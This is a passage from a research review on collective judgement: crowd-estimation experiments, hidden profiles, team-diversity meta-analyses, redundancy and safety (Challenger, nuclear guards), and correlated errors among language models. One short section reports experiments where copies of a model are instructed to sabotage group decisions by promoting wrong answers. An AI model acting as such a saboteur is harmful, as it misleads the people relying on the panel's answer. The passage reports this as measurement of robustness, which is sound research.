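The benefit of decentralisation also depends on whether people who are right are harder to sway than people who are wrong. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* distinguishes difficult questions, which people know they cannot answer, from tricky ones, which they are likely to answer confidently and wrongly. In its experiments, the trickiness of a question strongly affected the group's final accuracy, and most of the learning came from people who admitted they were undecided. On a tricky question, the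 people who refuse to change their minds may be the ones who are wrong.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Becker attributes the lack of collective improvement in Zurich to a sample too small to detect it. This is plausible, since both experiments found that influence reduces variety and helps individuals. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) offer another explanation in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, which reanalysed four experiments, including these two, with 2,885 participants and 54 tasks. Groups were more likely to improve after interacting when the first guesses included a few enormous ones. In those cases, giving some people more influence reduced the error, while equal influence worked better when the guesses were more evenly distributed.

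A small example shows why. Suppose the truth is 100, nine people guess 80 and one guesses 2,000, so their average is 272. If the group's answer is instead the midpoint between that average and the guess of one member chosen at random, it has a 90% chance of improving to 176 and a 10% chance of worsening to 1,136.

Almaatouq and colleagues' theory uses the probability of getting closer to the truth as its measure, and concentrated influence does much better on that measure here. But the expected error is 172 either way, and the worst error is six times as large with concentrated influence. They acknowledge that a different measure could change which arrangement looks best. Someone who cares mainly about rare severe failures might therefore reject an arrangement that is usually better. If all the guesses can be collected, using the median, which is 80 in this example, avoids the problem without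 giving anyone extra weight.

Their reanalysis also assumes that any interaction makes influence less equal than when everyone answered alone. This is reasonable because some people are more persuasive or stubborn than others, but in some of the groups the inequality is inferred from the fact that people interacted. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property for the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq and colleagues agree that it matters but find no structure that is best for every task.

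### Small groups that talk

Participants in the Zurich and online experiments exchanged only numbers, whereas those in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) could also give reasons. At a public event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people answered eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five, which had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again, individually.

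The main analysis used the 280 groups with complete records. The average of four group answers had an error 49.2% lower than the average of all 1,400 members' first answers. Averages improved by less than 3% on the questions that nobody had discussed, so a second attempt alone does not explain the gain. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 100 students, the participants mostly reported sharing arguments and reasoning together. Seven simple rules for combining the first answers, including taking the median and following the most confident person, all did worse than the groups.

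However, one group's answer was not significantly better than the average of its own five members' first guesses, and the combined answers of two groups were no better than those of ten people. A clear advantage appeared only when the researchers combined at least three groups. Discussion had made answers more alike within each group but more different between groups. Five revised answers, one from each of five groups, were together more accurate than all the first answers in the auditorium combined.

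Talking reduces variety within a group, but an organisation can keep some of it by having several groups work apart and then combining their answers. One large meeting, or several groups that all hear the same opening speaker, would lose this benefit. Keeping the groups small may also help. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), reviewing research on people with shared biases, cites evidence that small groups are more likely than large ones to find the truth, depending on how strong the bias is.

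### Facts that only one person knows

Sometimes no way of averaging opinions will work, because the evidence for the right answer is divided among people who each have a reason to prefer the wrong one. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. For example, five recruiters might be choosing between two applicants. All five know the same three strengths of the second applicant. The first has five equally important strengths, but each recruiter knows of only one, and each knows a different one. Despite their different information, all five therefore prefer the second applicant by three strengths to one, although together they know enough to prefer the first by five to three.

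Discussion could solve this, but it probably won't. If each recruiter has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all five has an 83% chance of coming up, while a fact known to only one has a 30% chance. On average, the panel will hear 2.5 of the second applicant's three strengths and only 1.5 of the first applicant's five.

In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to read about imaginary candidates for student president and choose one. When every student had all the information, most groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information among the students so that each saw only part of the case for that candidate, most groups chose someone else. In their discussions, members tended to support the candidates they already preferred and to favour information that everyone had.

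The experimenters arranged the facts to be misleading, so the failure rate does not measure how often real committees face a hidden profile. But the failures do show a weakness in the diversity claim, because adding people who know different things makes a decision more robust only if the others learn what they know. People have less reason to ask once the group has reached a confident early consensus.

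### Mixed juries and markets

In 2006 the psychologist Samuel Sommers reported a well-known experiment on mock juries that considered the case of a Black defendant. Some juries were all White, and others had both White and Black members. The mixed juries discussed a wider range of information. The Black jurors' contributions do not fully explain this, because White jurors in mixed groups also mentioned more facts and made fewer factual mistakes than White jurors in all-White groups. White jurors in mixed groups were also more lenient towards the defendant, even before discussion began.

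Demographic diversity can therefore affect how people prepare and listen, as well as what information they bring. But the experiment used a single type of case in which race was plainly relevant. Nobody could check the verdicts against a known truth, so fewer factual mistakes are a good sign but not proof that a jury reached the right verdict.

In 2014 Sheen Levine and colleagues published an experiment in which people in Southeast Asia and North America traded imaginary shares by computer. The participants had enough information to calculate what the shares were worth. Prices stayed closer to that value in ethnically mixed markets than in markets where all the traders had the same ethnicity, which had larger price bubbles. The researchers suggested that people put too much trust in the decisions of others who resembled them, and so copied mistakes they would otherwise have questioned.

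If that explanation is right, diversity helped by reducing trust, which made the traders' errors less correlated. Lower trust could be valuable in a market, where copying other traders can drive prices far from their true value. It might be less useful in a surgical team or a fire crew, whose members often have to act on a colleague's word without checking it. Short sessions among strangers are also a poor guide to how colleagues behave after working together for years.

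### The collective intelligence factor

Researchers have also studied whether some groups perform better than others whatever the task. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues gave small groups a range of tasks, including puzzles, brainstorming and moral judgements. Groups that did well on one tended to do well on the others, which the researchers attributed to a general factor analogous to individual intelligence. According to Cui and Yasseri's summary, this factor was not strongly related to the average or highest intelligence among a group's members. It was higher in groups that had members who were better at reading other people's feelings, shared the conversation more equally, or included more women.

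Equal turn-taking is the closest that most of these experiments come to measuring participation. It correlates with better group performance, but the researchers did not make some groups take equal turns. Equal conversation may improve a group's work, or members of a capable group may all have something useful to add. Counting turns also does not show whether anyone listened or whether each member had any power to stop a bad decision.

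Other researchers have disputed the factor. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the evidence in 2017 and questioned whether one general factor explained it. That year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported new experiments in which members' individual intelligence accounted for most of the differences between groups. A 2021 meta-analysis by Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues supported the general factor, and found that how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. The meta-analysis is not an independent test, because Woolley co-wrote it, but it draws on many more groups than the original experiments. There seems to be better evidence that how members work together matters than that their individual ability matters little.

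### From short tasks to institutions

The great strength of these experiments is that they can measure error exactly, because the correct answers are known. Institutions often never learn whether their decisions were right. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest that a group which regularly does the same kind of task could use its past results to decide how to share influence. A weather service could do this easily, but a court or hiring committee could not, because it seldom learns what would have happened if it had decided otherwise.

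Most of the experiments also remove conflicts of interest. In Zurich, nobody could earn more by misleading the others. Navajas and colleagues limit their conclusion to general-knowledge questions where people can easily recognise a good answer and nobody votes strategically. Members of a real committee may want a larger budget for their department or want to please whoever decides on promotions.

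Some of the Zurich students entered absurdly large numbers for fun, and in one condition they did so to see how far they could move the average. Lorenz and colleagues removed these entries before the analysis, and Navajas and colleagues also discarded extreme answers. Excluding such answers makes sense in a study of honest error, but a study of resistance to capture would need to keep them and measure the damage they did.

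Becker and colleagues also had only 13 networks of each kind, which was enough to detect a 10% improvement in ordinary accuracy but too few to compare rare severe failures.

None of the participants had to carry out the group's decision. A mock jury's verdict is not enforced, and a student who disagrees with an estimate of the Swiss murder rate has no task to refuse. The experiments therefore provide evidence on the diversity claim, but they hardly test the part of the participation claim that depends on people's power to withhold cooperation.

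## Field studies of team diversity, speaking up and redundancy

Work teams, unlike most groups of volunteers, have to carry out their decisions, but it is harder to tell why they succeed or fail.

### Diverse teams and average performance

*The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) is the most comprehensive meta-analysis of its subject so far. It statistically combines 2,638 correlations between diversity and performance from 615 reports, found by searching in 13 languages. The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, which made it harder to choose an analysis because it gave the answer they wanted.

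Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences in performance that diversity accounts for.

| Kind of diversity | Most common measures | Correlations collected | Average correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Gender, age | 1,105 | 0.014 | 0.02% |
| Cognitive | Level and subject of education | 747 | 0.020 | 0.04% |
| Job-related | Length of service, job function | 786 | 0.042 | 0.18% |

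Even the largest of these average correlations, 0.042, accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in performance between teams. If diversity and performance both follow bell curves, a correlation of that size means that the more diverse of two randomly chosen teams will perform better about 51.3% of the time. All three averages were statistically distinguishable from zero but well below 0.1, the smallest correlation Wallrich and colleagues had decided in advance to treat as substantial.

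Earlier meta-analyses gave similar results. In 2012 Hans van Dijk and colleagues combined 146 studies and found average correlations with performance of −0.02 for demographic diversity, −0.01 for differences in deeper traits such as personality, and 0.05 for job-related diversity. In 2010 Günter Stahl and colleagues found that cultural diversity had almost no relationship with overall performance but a correlation of 0.16 with creativity. In 2011 Suzanne Bell and colleagues found that gender and ethnic diversity had a negative link with performance in field studies but no link in laboratory studies, so laboratory results may not apply to workplaces.

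The correlations vary widely around these averages. Wallrich and colleagues estimated that 80% of the underlying correlations lie between −0.167 and 0.215, so diversity may noticeably help or hurt in some settings. A common explanation is that a mixed team has more knowledge to draw on, but its members may also divide into an "us" and a "them". Traylor, Dinh and colleagues, who combined 406 results from 38,304 teams, found that demographic diversity was associated with more of this division.

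Wallrich and colleagues therefore looked for conditions that might change how diversity relates to performance. Cognitive and job-related diversity had a more positive relationship with performance when tasks were complex. In research and development teams, the average correlation between all types of diversity and performance was 0.058, compared with 0.020 in other teams. How long a team had existed and how closely its members had to cooperate made no consistent difference. The relationship was less positive in countries where people more readily accept large differences in power, perhaps because junior members there are less able to disagree. However, a country's culture is only a rough guide to how one team works. Each of the conditions chosen in advance explained less than 5% of the variation between results.

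These findings are strong evidence against the claim that any team will perform better if it becomes more diverse. They are weaker evidence about cognitive diversity, because the original studies mostly measured education rather than how people reasoned. Studies also reported significant negative correlations for demographic diversity only about a third as often as the statistical model predicted. This may reflect selective publication, so the true average may be even lower than 0.014.

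### The dispute over company profits

The best-known claims about diversity concern company profits. The consulting firm McKinsey published reports in 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2023 that linked racial and ethnic diversity among executives to higher profit margins. The 2020 report, *Diversity Wins*, covered more than 1,000 large companies in 15 countries and claimed that the relationship between diversity and financial success had strengthened. *Does Diversity Deliver Better Firm Financial Performance* (Hand and Green, 2021) quotes Vivian Hunt, who co-wrote the first three reports, as saying that diversity was "driving real business results".

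Green and Hand (2024), in *McKinsey's Diversity Matters/Delivers/Wins Results Revisited*, applied McKinsey's tests to the large American companies in the S&P 500 at the end of 2019. They found no statistically significant relationship between the racial and ethnic diversity of executives and profit margins, sales growth or total returns to shareholders. Because McKinsey had chosen its own set of companies from around the world, the study tested whether the result held elsewhere and does not show that McKinsey miscalculated.

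The timing of McKinsey's measurements is a more serious problem. Hand told Chicago Booth, a business school, that McKinsey measured profits over three or four years and the diversity of executives only at the end of that period. Green interprets the correlation to mean that companies already doing well might have had more time and money to spend on diversity.

McKinsey itself warned in 2015 that correlation was not causation. The economist Alex Edmans writes in *Discernment matters even more* that McKinsey's 2023 report repeatedly defended its methods as consistent with its earlier work. Consistency does not resolve the objection about timing, because a method can give the same misleading result several times. Wallrich and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.011 between the diversity of top management and company finances, and could not rule out a correlation of zero.

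### Why averages do not measure robustness

Even a reliable link between diversity and average performance would not show whether diversity makes decisions more robust. Suppose one bank's lending committee loses £1 million every year, while another's loses nothing in 19 years out of 20 and £20 million in the remaining year. Their average losses are identical. But a bank with £10 million in reserve could absorb the first committee's loss in any given year, and it would fail in the second committee's bad year. A study that missed the bad year would rank the second committee higher.

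Studies that measured volatility directly have had conflicting results. In *Board Diversity, Firm Risk, and Corporate Policies* (2018), Gennaro Bernile, Vineet Bhagwat and Scott Yonker combined several traits, including gender, age, ethnicity and education, into one measure of diversity. They found that companies with more diverse boards had less volatile share prices and followed less risky financial policies. To test whether diversity caused these differences, they used variation in how easily companies could recruit directors from elsewhere. In *Board Ancestral Diversity and Firm-Performance Volatility* (2019), Mariassunta Giannetti and Mengxin Zhao measured diversity by where directors' ancestors came from. Companies with more diverse boards produced more patents, but their performance was more volatile and their decisions less predictable.

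Both results could be correct, since they use different measures of diversity and a board that tries unusual strategies may gain or lose more than its rivals. Neither directly tests whether a company can survive a shock, because a volatile company may never come close to failing and a steady one may be exposed to a danger that has not yet arrived.

### Speaking up

A team can correct an error only if someone notices it and the others find out. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, compared medication errors in eight hospital units and expected the better-run units to have fewer, but they had more recorded errors. She concluded that nurses in those units were probably more willing to report mistakes. She later developed the idea of psychological safety, a shared belief that team members can admit a mistake or disagree without being punished or humiliated. Eight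 units are too few to prove her explanation, but the study shows how error counts can make a team that hides its mistakes look safer.

Psychological safety might also determine whether diversity helps, because an unusual view can't help a team if the person who holds it keeps quiet. Wallrich and colleagues planned to test this but found that too few studies reported psychological safety. One study they cite found that it improved the relationship between nationality diversity and performance, while another had mixed results.

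Studies of organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents show in more detail what happens after someone speaks up. In the 1980s researchers at Berkeley began to study these "high-reliability organisations", as they called them, including air traffic control and electricity companies. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) described flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. The crews performed very well, even though they were young and largely inexperienced and half the officers left every year.

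*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) summarises the practices that this research credits for such records. Staff worry about possible failures, distrust simple explanations and pay close attention to daily operations. In a crisis, decisions pass to the people who know most about the problem, whatever their rank. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

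Paul Schulman, who studied the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California, argued in 1993 that disagreement could be a safeguard. He used the term "conceptual slack" for differences in how people in an organisation think its technology works. These differences slow decisions, but they also make it less likely that everyone will act on the same mistaken theory. This is perhaps the closest field evidence for the claim that diversity makes collective decisions more robust, although a case study of one plant cannot show how many accidents the disagreement prevented.

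The sailor's power to abort a landing supports part of the participation claim, because it is a power to refuse. Leveson and colleagues point out, however, that the sailor cannot order an aircraft to land. Sending an aircraft round again is almost always safe over an empty sea, but at a busy airport, pilots who abandoned a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. A veto is therefore most useful when stopping is safe and the person stopping the process does not need to know what is happening elsewhere.

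Front-line operators have prevented some accidents by ignoring unsafe procedures and caused others by ignoring safe ones. Leveson and colleagues observe that people can usually tell the two cases apart only afterwards.

### Dissent before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Unusually cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned about the cold.

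All four senior managers at Thiokol heard this warning and at first supported a delay. The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted at length in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy*, says that they changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that the joint had a second O-ring. They believed the second would seal if the first did not, but the cold affected both.

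Accounts differ on why the objection failed. The official inquiry emphasised pressure to launch on schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA had gradually come to treat abnormal results as acceptable, and that the engineers lost the argument because they lacked the kind of data its rules required. Sagan thinks both explanations miss the false confidence that came from having a backup. These causes could have worked together, and all are compatible with people sincerely trying to avoid an accident.

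The engineers could object, but unlike the sailor on the carrier, they could not stop the launch themselves. They also had to show that launching was dangerous, rather than the managers having to show that it was safe. In this case, at least, having people with the right doubts present and speaking up did not make the decision safer.

### When backups make a system less safe

The second O-ring was an example of redundancy, which means having more than one way to do the same job. If a car has two brake circuits that fail independently, each one time in ten, it will lose both only one time in 100. A third such circuit reduces this to one time in 1,000. The benefit depends on the circuits failing independently, as it does with Condorcet's voters.

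In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow questioned whether adding safeguards makes systems safer. He was concerned with systems that are complex, meaning their parts can interact in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand, and tightly coupled, meaning trouble in one part spreads before people can stop it. Perrow called accidents in such systems normal because he thought they followed from the design, even if they were rare. Each safeguard adds parts and interactions, so it may cause the kind of accident it was supposed to prevent.

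Researchers from the high-reliability school replied that some organisations had operated dangerous systems safely for long periods, so they must be doing something right. They attributed this partly to redundancy. On aircraft carriers, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft, and a senior officer oversees them. *Organizing for Reliability*, which recounts the early research, stresses that these organisations combined such measures with a particular mindset and culture. The school did not claim that backups alone were enough.

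It is hard to say who won this argument. Leveson and colleagues, who criticise both sides, ask whether a plane crash proves Perrow right or the long decline in crashes proves him wrong. Perrow placed aircraft and nuclear weapons among the systems most prone to accidents, but commercial flying is very safe and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated accidentally. He also admitted that he might have judged some systems' complexity partly by how often they failed, which would make the theory circular.

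The high-reliability researchers chose organisations for their good records. Other organisations might have followed the same practices and still had accidents. The researchers also observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence, and air traffic control had used much the same technology for decades. A company that must bring out new products and meet deadlines may be unable to copy their practices.

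Leveson and colleagues suggest that the two sides were often discussing different systems. Redundancy works well against random failures of individual parts, especially when trouble spreads slowly, but it does not correct a faulty design. The Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 because its landing legs produced a signal when they unfolded, and the software treated this as touchdown and shut off the engines. The legs and the software both worked as specified, so a second copy of the software would have shut off the engines too.

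Other safeguards are often better than a backup. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. This loosens the coupling that Perrow warned about without adding another person to check each decision.

### Sagan's extra guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan gave three reasons why more guards could make the sites less secure.

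An extra component may cause the others to fail. Sagan imagines an aircraft on which 40% of engine failures, such as fires, disable all the other engines too. Suppose that each engine fails on one flight in 100 and that the aircraft can fly on any one of them. With one engine, it will lose all power on 1% of flights. With two, this falls to 0.8%, but with three it rises to 1.2%, because the third engine adds more risk of fire than protection. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of calculation when it gave the 777 two engines. An extra guard poses a similar risk if he is working for the attackers.

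*Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) distinguishes failures that spread from one part to another, as in the engine fire, from failures with a common outside cause, such as the cold that affected both O-rings. Screening each new guard might prevent the first kind of failure but would not help if every guard relied on the same broken alarm.

People such as guards can also shirk because, unlike redundant brake circuits, they know about each other and expect others to do the job. Conte and Jacobs (1997) likewise argued in *Redundant systems influences on performance* that a person's effort in a system with backups depends on how reliable the other parts seem. This may also apply to someone checking a machine's output.

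Finally, extra protection can encourage people to take more risks. Sagan's examples include the second O-ring and child-resistant aspirin bottles, which some parents became less careful about putting away.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply published alongside Sagan's article, accepts that guards affect one another but shows how much the conclusion depends on the numbers. In Sagan's model of shirking, a single guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard lowers everyone's individual chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn tried reducing it by 15% or 5% of its current value instead. If one successful guard is enough, the chance that the group stops the attack is as follows:

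| Number of guards | Each loses 15 points | Each loses 15% | Each loses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In the first model, hiring a third guard is a mistake and six guards are useless, while in the last, hiring a sixth still does no harm. There was no public data to show which model was closest to the truth, but Bunn doubted the first because experienced organisations around the world employ large guard forces.

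More guards can also make each one more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be outgunned, but they might stay if they thought they could win. One traitor could be disastrous if five guards faced three attackers, but would probably make little difference among twenty guards. A larger force can also require two people to be present for any critical task. But Bunn adds dangers that Sagan had not mentioned, such as guards exhausted by overtime and hurried background checks on new recruits.

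Later theoretical work supported the warning but did not show how often it applies. *Redundancy and Reliability* used a mathematical model of people who can rely on one another's efforts and found that adding team members could make a system less reliable. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a security system with increasing numbers of guards and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms.

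Bunn proposed using mock attacks to test how real guard forces of different sizes perform. American nuclear sites already held such exercises, using harmless weapons like those in laser tag, and had corrected weaknesses they found. But the guards know when an exercise is happening, so it is a poor way to find out whether they shirk on an ordinary shift.

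## Measurements of whether AI models make the same mistakes

Two AI models may make the same mistakes. Most of the recent measurements of how often this happens concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn to produce text from large collections of writing. An organisation can easily buy several of them and have them vote or check one another's work.

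### Agreement on wrong answers

How often two models give the same answer mostly reflects how accurate they are, so two good models will agree often even if they have no weaknesses in common. Suppose two models answer questions with four options each, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on about 81% of the questions if each is right 90% of the time, but on only about a third if each is right half the time.

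*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. On Helm, a public leaderboard with records of 71 models answering 14,042 four-option questions, pairs of models matched about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

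More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model of the Helm data, the errors of two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 percentage points more often, while coming from the same company added only about 2 points. On the other leaderboard, accuracy added about 5 points and coming from the same company about 7. Two models on Helm, one sold by Google and the other by a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

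The chance figure of one third is probably too low, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The answer key may also be mistaken, and then two models that give the same correct answer appear to share an error. This should affect accurate models most, since they make fewer real mistakes. Tieman and Markou allowed for tempting answers by checking how often other models' wrong answers to the same question matched. Their 38 models still failed together more often than this baseline predicted, though some of the excess may be due to certain questions being hard for every model.

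Someone who needs at least one of two models to be right cares more about how often both are wrong on the same question than about how often they give the same wrong answer. Correlations between the models' errors measure these joint failures more directly.

### What a panel of models is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Across 1,000 such items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of judges, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items; if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

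The majority was right on 72.0% of these items and the best single model on 71.8%. On two similar sets of items, the best model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 models on the same three kinds of item and found that they were still worth only about two independent votes.

The correlations reported for forecasting are higher but harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, so the three together were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. All three tended to overestimate the chance of a yes.

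The events in question had already happened, so some answers may have been in the models' training data. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions because all three models had been extremely confident and right, but removing these left the average correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78. This test would not catch a leaked answer that only one or two of the models had learned.

A more serious problem is that the error was the forecast minus the outcome, so an unpredictable outcome pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. Suppose every event is a coin toss, and two forecasters' estimates scatter independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors will have a correlation of about 0.86, even though their judgements have only the correct odds in common. The high correlations in the Metaculus data may therefore come partly from outcomes that no forecaster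 could have foreseen.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of the same small model trade in a simulated market, where the price of an answer rose as traders bet on it. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made the ten equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one copy working alone (70.2%), and markets with up to 40 copies did no better.

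Each trial used only 50 two-option questions, taken from a test of common misconceptions. Such questions probably make shared errors more frequent than in ordinary work. The copies could also see the market price before they traded, but this does not explain the result, because copies of several models that answered separately still had a correlation of 0.68.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested fifteen newer models on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law that legal experts had reviewed. A majority vote of the models scored 0.843, compared with 0.905 for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

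Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help is true only for someone who already knows which model is best. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and their average score was about 0.75. A law firm that picked a model at random could have ended up with the worst, which scored 0.577. Voting protected against choosing a bad model, but not against mistakes that most of the models shared.

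Flaws in the test may have caused some of those mistakes. Among the ten hardest questions, two asked about an official document that the models had not seen, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Shared failure on questions like these is weak evidence of how the models would do with a complete case file.

### Applicants whom every employer rejects

Shared errors affect more people when many organisations rely on the same few models. Kim and colleagues had 20 language models score 60 CVs for 30 jobs, and then simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers had chosen independently, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview (0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. If all of them had used the same model, 75% would have received none.

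But the 0.3% assumes that employers choose at random, which isn't the ideal. Twenty employers who all judged applicants perfectly for the same job would interview the same quarter and reject the same 75%. The 20% therefore combines shared errors with shared good judgement, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that rejection by every employer may be acceptable for applicants who are clearly unsuitable. The 20% is still a useful warning that applicants may not get many independent chances even when employers buy different models.

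Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, described earlier, showed that employers who share an algorithm can end up with worse hires. In 2024 Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, who both later worked on the study of correlated errors, considered the effect on applicants. With a fixed number of vacancies, about as many people go without work whether employers share a model or use separate ones. But under a shared model, successful applicants tend to receive several offers and can take the one they like best, so sharing a model can benefit applicants on average.

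Kim and colleagues tested these predictions by simulating 60 applicants and 30 employers with one vacancy each. When all employers used one model, the applicants who found jobs came closest to their first choices, as Peng and Garg had predicted. The employers did worse than with any other selection of language models, because they were less likely to hire the applicants whom people had rated highest. Employers did best with the latest models from different companies, which were more alike than a random selection of models but also more accurate, so accuracy mattered more than diversity in this case.

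A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. When employers chose at random, someone who applied for 30 jobs was about seven times as likely to find work as someone who applied for one, but only about twice as likely when all employers used the same model. This helps people who lack the time to send many applications.

But the average benefit to applicants covers only those who found jobs. If employers keep the same model, people it wrongly ranks low this year will probably miss out again next year. Peng and Garg's result does not cover the harm of being rejected repeatedly because of the same mistake.

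### Attempts to make models differ

Defenders of automated decisions can reply that an organisation could use models with different training, give them different roles or change how they share information. Studies from 2026 suggest that each of these can help, though usually less than one would expect from the number of models.

Training is one cause of the similarity. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same models before and after preference optimisation, a training stage that teaches a model to give the kinds of answer that people or other models have rated highly. In the Tulu 3 family of models, this raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 for a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a larger one. But it also raised the larger model's accuracy from 68% to 78%, so skipping it to gain variety would mean losing much accuracy.

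Models from different developers make less closely correlated errors. In the same study, models from four families had an average error correlation of 0.40. At that level, ten models would be worth about 2.2 independent forecasters instead of 1.4. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which reviews research on software written by AI, reports similarly mixed results. In one experiment, a vote among three versions of a program reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining different models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent.

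Models from different families can still make similar mistakes. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the mistakes of two models from different families were more alike than those of a large and a small model from the same family. Checking helped more when the checker and the original judge disagreed more, but the study compared only six arrangements. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a different kind of AI model, built to make judgements, and found that language models also made nearly all of its confident errors.

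An organisation may therefore need to measure how its models behave before it combines them. Tieman and Markou propose compressing the text that models write, as a computer does to make a file smaller. Two texts with patterns in common take up less space when compressed together than separately. After adjusting for simple features such as how often each character appears, they found that the pairs of models with the most distinct patterns had about half as much excess shared failure as the most similar pairs. Differences in what the texts meant did not predict excess shared failure.

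The compression scores came from answers to open-ended prompts and the failures from ten separate sets of test questions, so the method might predict problems that nobody has seen yet. But the relationship between scores and failures was weak, and Tieman and Markou did not test whether groups chosen with this method make better decisions.

Li and colleagues chose groups of models by starting with the five or seven most accurate and replacing at most two of them. This increased their measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and raised accuracy, but by no more than 1.1 percentage points. The models they removed ranked among the top six individually, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. This resembles the Hong-Page result, in which a weaker solver can add more to a team than another strong one that uses the same methods. However, they used the correct answers to choose the groups, and an organisation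 would have those only for cases it had already checked.

Giving copies of one model different roles can make their errors less similar. When Begin and colleagues assigned ten copies roles such as sceptic and subject expert, the correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44, with no loss of accuracy. The ten copies were then equivalent to about two independent forecasters, nearly as many as a mixture of two model families.

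How copies of a model exchange information also matters, and the best method may depend on how many copies are trying to mislead the group. When Begin and colleagues instructed one of ten copies to promote wrong answers, debate produced the right answer 74.0% of the time and the market 67.6%. When nine of the ten were saboteurs, debate fell to 44.0%, while the market fell only to 59.6%. An organisation that chose debate because it ordinarily performs better would be more vulnerable if an attacker gained control of most of the copies.

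*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) tested a wider range of rules in artificial tasks. In one task, several reports repeated the same wrong clue. Voting and debate did not remove the error, but a rule that required agents to check each report against the original record did. With this rule, a small model scored 68 percentage points higher than a much larger one without it. In another task, each agent held only some of the clues needed to find the answer, much like the recruiters with a hidden profile. The small model was right 26% of the time when the rules left it without some of the clues, and every time when they gave it all of them.

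These gains depended on having something reliable to check. In a simulation where agents could profit from false reports, inspecting a tenth of the reports roughly doubled accuracy, but penalties had no effect if inspectors could not recognise false reports. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the most capable models Han tested, gained nothing from the rules in three kinds of task, apparently because it could infer the same information without them. The tasks were mostly artificial, so it is unclear how often real organisations would see gains as large as the small model's.

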